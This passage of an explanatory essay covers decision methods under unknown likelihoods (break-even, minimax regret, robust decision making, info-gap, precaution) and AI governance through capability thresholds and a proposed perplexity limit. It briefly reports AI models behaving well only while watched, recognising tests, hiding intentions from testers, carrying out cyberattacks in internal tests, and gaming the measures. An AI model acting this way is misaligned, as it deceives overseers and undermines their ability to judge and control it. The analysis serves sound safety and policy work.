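Bayesians also say that a single probability can express ignorance, if one looks at how much new evidence changes it. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's method gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and one more head raises it only to 50.5%. For a coin that nobody has tossed, the method also gives 50%, but a single head raises it to 67%.

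Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic reply. In his example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices do fit if red has a chance of exactly 1/3, blue has a chance anywhere between 0 and 2/3, and people prefer bets with known odds.

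This is good evidence that people care about the difference between known and unknown odds, but it doesn't prove that they should. Some may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. In some experiments, the pattern was also less common than people usually assume.

The person who wrote "2%" on a chart may know how easily that number would change, but the manager reading it doesn't. Goerlandt and Reniers similarly note that equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question on similar grounds whether probabilities alone can reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. A Bayesian could accept all this and still use one number to choose an action, as long as the chart also showed the reader the evidence.

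### Do these displays improve decisions?

There seems to be little direct evidence that any of these displays help people make better decisions. Goerlandt and Reniers compare the diagrams by arguing for their strengths and weaknesses, not by testing them on managers. Lohn says he has yet to see anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk. Taarup (2025) writes in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* that the effectiveness of strength-of-knowledge ratings in such government reports needs more debate.

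In experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, a standard grid hardly helped people more than a short paragraph did. A coloured kite or a segmented bubble could also turn out to be little better than text.

Readers could also misuse a plain range. Someone who wants a single figure for the leak might take the midpoint of 0.05% and 24%, which is about 12%. Someone else might take the geometric mean, which is about 1.1%. Their figures would differ by a factor of 11, though both came from the same row.

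## How can a decision be made when the likelihood is unknown?

The booth's staff put the yearly chance of a leak between 0.05% and 24%, and the company still has to decide what to do with its pictures. Suppose it has three options, with invented losses for one year. The losses are in arbitrary units and include harm to customers as well as money.

| Option | Cost without a leak | Cost with a leak |
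|---|---|---|
| Keep the pictures | 0 | 100 |
| Delete them within a day | 4 | 12 |
| Store none | 10 | 10 |

Deletion is assigned a loss of 4 because customers can't come back next week for another print. Storing none is assigned a loss of 10 because the company also can't offer same-day reprints or look into complaints.

If p is the chance of a leak, the expected costs are 100p for keeping, 4 + 8p for deleting and 10 for storing none. Keeping and deleting cost the same when 100p = 4 + 8p, which gives a p of about 4.3%. Deleting and storing none cost the same when p is 75%. Deleting is therefore the cheapest option on average if the chance of a leak is between 4.3% and 75%. In this method, called break-even analysis, the company finds the probabilities at which its choice would change, instead of estimating the probability and then choosing.

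The staff's range includes 4.3% but stays well below 75%, so storing no pictures is never the cheapest option within it. The company only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 4.3%. Hired testers could justify keeping the pictures by showing that an attack succeeds less than about 5.4% of the time.

But the answer may not be worth paying for. If the company deletes its pictures and the true chance is 0.05%, it spends about 4 more than it had to. If it keeps them and the true chance is 24%, its expected cost is 18 higher than if it had deleted them. A company that already plans to delete can save at most about 4 a year by learning the true chance, so it shouldn't spend more than that on tests meant only to settle this choice.

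The costs are guesses too. If a leak did ten times as much harm, whether or not the company deleted its pictures, the break-even points would fall to about 0.4% and 7.5%. Each of the three options would then be the cheapest for some likelihoods in the staff's range.

### Rules that use only the costs

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under the minimax rule, the company compares the worst cost of each option (100, 12 and 10) and chooses the lowest, so it stores no pictures. Compared with deletion, this costs 6 more in a year without a leak and 2 less in a year with one. It lowers the average cost only if a leak is more than 75% likely, so a company that follows the rule acts as if it believed a leak were that likely.

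Under the minimax regret rule, the company compares each option with the one that would have been cheapest in hindsight:

| Option | Regret without a leak | Regret with a leak | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pictures | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Delete them within a day | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Store none | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Deletion has the smallest greatest regret, which agrees with the break-even analysis for most of the possible probabilities. But under this rule, adding an option that the company rejects can change its choice among the others, which many decision theorists consider irrational. Suppose an insurer offers, for 50 a year, to cover every loss from a leak and refund the premium if one occurs. With the policy, a leak would cost the company 0, so the greatest regrets become 100 for keeping, 12 for deleting, 10 for storing none and 50 for the insurance. The company would now store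 none instead of deleting.

### Testing the options against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), set out a method for long-term policy that became known as robust decision making. They worked at RAND, an American research organisation. A robust option is one that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is seldom the best. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the computing is there to improve decisions and not predictions. In outline, the method goes like this:

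1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, the options, the things they don't know, and a model that connects them.
2. A computer works out how each option would do in each of many futures, often thousands.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which a promising option fails.
4. They change the option to deal with those conditions, or invent a new one, and run the model again.
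5. The decision makers compare the options that remain and choose.

A small version for the booth could use 12 futures, which combine four chances of a leak (0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%) with three levels of harm if the pictures leak (20, 100 and 1,000). Deletion costs 4 and prevents 92% of the harm, as in the first table. An option counts as acceptable if its expected cost is within 5 of the lowest expected cost.

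| Option | Futures in which it is cheapest | Futures in which it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pictures | 7 | 8 |
| Delete them within a day | 4 | 11 |
| Store none | 1 | 3 |

Keeping the pictures is most often the cheapest option, but deletion is more robust because it fails only when a leak is 20% likely and does 1,000 of harm. In that case, deletion costs 20 and storing no pictures costs 10. At step 4, the team might therefore look for a way to quickly stop storing pictures if attacks became common or thieves found a new use for faces.

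Critics object that the result depends on who chose the futures. Succeeding in 11 of 12 futures looks like a 92% chance of success, but nobody has shown that the 12 are equally likely, and a team could improve an option's score by adding futures that suit it. Defenders can reply that the counts only serve to find weaknesses. Once the team knows where deletion fails, it can ask how likely that future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the only other future has a 5% chance of a leak and a harm of 100. Storing none is then better on average only if that future is at least 36% likely, so two people who put its likelihood at 1% and 10% can both vote for deletion.

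This doesn't help with futures that nobody thought of. If a new law fined companies for storing faces even for an hour, deletion could do badly in a way that none of the 12 futures covers. Lempert (2015) calls the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination" and wants it to support discussion among people, not dictate conclusions. The computer can combine uncertainties in more ways than people can, but people have to name those uncertainties first.

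### How wrong can the guess be?

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong that guess could be before an option stops being good enough. The company first sets the highest expected cost it will accept. An option's robustness is the largest error in the guess at which its expected cost stays within that limit.

Suppose the best guess for the leak is 2% a year, and the error is the factor by which the true chance exceeds it:

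| Highest acceptable cost | Keep the pictures | Delete them within a day | Store none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times | Never meets it | Never meets it |
| 8 | 4 times | 25 times | Never meets it |
| 10 | 5 times | 37.5 times | Always meets it |

The table shows that the company can tolerate a larger error in its guess if it accepts a higher cost. To keep the cost at 3 or less, it has to keep the pictures, and the guess must be nearly right. If it accepts a cost of up to 8, it can delete them and stay within that limit even if the guess is 25 times too low.

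One objection to info-gap analysis is that it still relies on unstated assumptions about probability. An option that tolerates a 25-fold error is worth more than one that tolerates a 4-fold error only if errors between those sizes are reasonably likely. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has also argued that searching outward from a guess makes little sense when the guess may be wildly wrong.

The first objection has a good answer in a case like this one. With a limit of 8, deleting the pictures is good enough if the chance of a leak is at most 50%, while keeping them is good enough only if it is at most 8%. Deletion therefore meets the limit whenever keeping them does, and no set of probabilities could make keeping them more likely to meet it. This answer fails when there are several unknowns. One option may meet the limit despite large errors in the estimated chance of a leak, and another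 despite large errors in the estimated harm, so the analyst has to decide which kind of error matters more. Sniedovich's objection is harder to answer. Analysts can repeat the calculation from several guesses, but that is close to robust decision making.

### When should the worst case decide?

The precautionary principle has mild and strong versions. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strongest versions require people to prevent the worst outcome however unlikely it is, which for the booth means storing no pictures.

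The usual objection is that this is too cautious, and may not give an answer, because precautions have dangers of their own. If the company stores no pictures, it can't use them to find out whether its working booths miss the smiles of older customers. A child might die because an agency used the tool that screens for child abuse, or because the agency decided not to use it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, replies that decision makers should choose by the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. The threat must also be realistic. The booth company doesn't meet these conditions with the costs in the first table, because the worst cost of deletion is 12, which is hardly unacceptable next to a guaranteed cost of 10. The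 case for storing no pictures is stronger for a booth outside a women's refuge, where a leaked picture could reveal to a violent man where his former partner is living.

For AI, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends an approach closer to the mild version. Because regulators face deep uncertainty and never have enough information, policymakers should be able to act early, expand their response, adjust it as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. This advice is sensible, but policymakers still have to work out how early to act and where to set the thresholds.

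### Plans with triggers

A company can also decide now what it will do if things change. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making*, a page on planning water supplies, divides such a plan into actions to take now, signposts to watch, and investments to put off. Planners can then avoid paying for a new water source that turns out to be unnecessary.

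The booth company could delete its pictures every night and watch two signposts, failed deletions and strangers' attempts to log in. If deletion fails twice in a month, or a stranger logs in, the booths stop storing pictures until somebody fixes the fault. The company can make this plan without agreeing on how likely a leak is.

With such a plan, the signal may come too late. A configuration mistake left ClarityCheck's database open, and counting login attempts would not have revealed it. Managers can also explain away an inconvenient trigger. The company can reduce both problems by choosing signposts that come well before the harm and by giving someone outside the product team the power to act on them. It still needs a first step that is safe enough while it waits, since nobody can take back a leaked picture.

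*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulations to test a rule of this type for AI. The rule gives an AI less authority over decisions when the evidence about its behaviour gets worse, and more when the evidence improves. In the simulations, people stepped in more often when the AI was performing badly and less often when it was reliable. But the researchers created the good and bad conditions themselves. The rule also works by updating probabilities, so it needs a model of how a failing AI looks from outside. An AI that behaved well only while being watched could gain authority under this rule.

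### Thresholds on what a system can do

Regulators and companies often avoid estimating likelihood. They can rank harms by severity first, as the UN's human rights principles recommend when a company can't address every harm at once, or they can replace likelihood with something they can measure.

For the most advanced AI, that is usually a capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

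The resulting promises have the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". Open Philanthropy, an American funder, points out that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can accept them. A sceptic expects never to have to act on the promise because models won't reach the threshold, while a worried person wants the safeguards in place when they do. The same funder warns that these promises depend on accurate tests.

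Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in 2024. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what matters, but much harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

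Whoever sets a capability threshold still relies on an estimate of probability, openly or not. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* objects that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, because a capability score leaves out who would attack, whom they would target and what would stop them. It surveys five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that all of them combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. It recommends the same for AI, but acknowledges that developers can't yet give such guarantees about systems whose internal workings they don't understand.

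Tests can also become too easy. A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails it. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is a growing problem for companies that justify a release partly by showing that the risk is no higher than a certain level. Once a model passes every test, the company can't tell how much more the model could do.

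### What the EU's code and one company's policy require

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. They may give the result as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a range of percentages, so a chart like the booth's could satisfy the code.

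To decide whether a risk is acceptable under the code, companies must define tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, and companies must leave a safety margin. But the code sets no maximum probability of disaster. Each company describes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts check the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have already set.

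Companies can also revise the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through three versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Revisions may well be improvements, since a threshold from two years ago can be badly out of date. Outsiders need to compare the old and new wording to judge whether they are, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons.

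The report states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, pervasive and undiscovered tendency to act against the company's intentions. It gives four arguments for this, two of which support a rating of "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that could hide its intentions from testers might undermine several of them at once. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

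Anthropic changes its ratings when new evidence arrives. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for one risk, that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". It did so after incidents that included three of its models carrying out cyberattacks during internal tests. The labels show that the estimate rose, but by themselves they don't show how far.

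### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a yardstick that doesn't refer to any particular danger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text in small pieces known as tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a test text of N tokens, where Pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next,

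log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log Pᵢ.

Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model's next-token predictions are on average about as uncertain as the outcome of a coin toss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central part of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

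There may not be much time to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one.

A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The reason they give in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is human control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,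 Constantin (2026) notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting models by it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, doesn't count towards the measure.

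There is good evidence that perplexity misses a lot of what makes models more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) covers models whose weights anyone can download. Capability rose about 52% as fast among those models with equal perplexity as it did among the best of them overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning after reaching the cap, which would make the effect smaller.

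Davidmanheim explains that comparing companies by log-perplexity is difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.7 and 0.5, and only the first exceeds a limit of 0.6. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference.

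Deliberate gaming is a harder problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears incapable by that measure. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could try subtler ones. The booth company could similarly get around a limit of 1,000 stored pictures by moving the rest to a contractor's server.

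Larsen and colleagues also expect that, under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that go unused. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, though they prefer others. They think a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies and auditors could improve a flawed standard over time.

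Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would not be enough to decide where the limit belongs. If nobody knows what a model will be able to do at 0.69, the likelihood that it will do harm is also unknown. The number can be used as a point to stop and check, roughly as Pachocki proposes, but not as evidence that models within the limit are safe.

Companies can also delay development for a set time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A company can set a waiting period without estimating a probability or choosing a measure, and can't shorten it by adjusting a test. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company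 keeps to it, and 14 days may be too short to examine a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.
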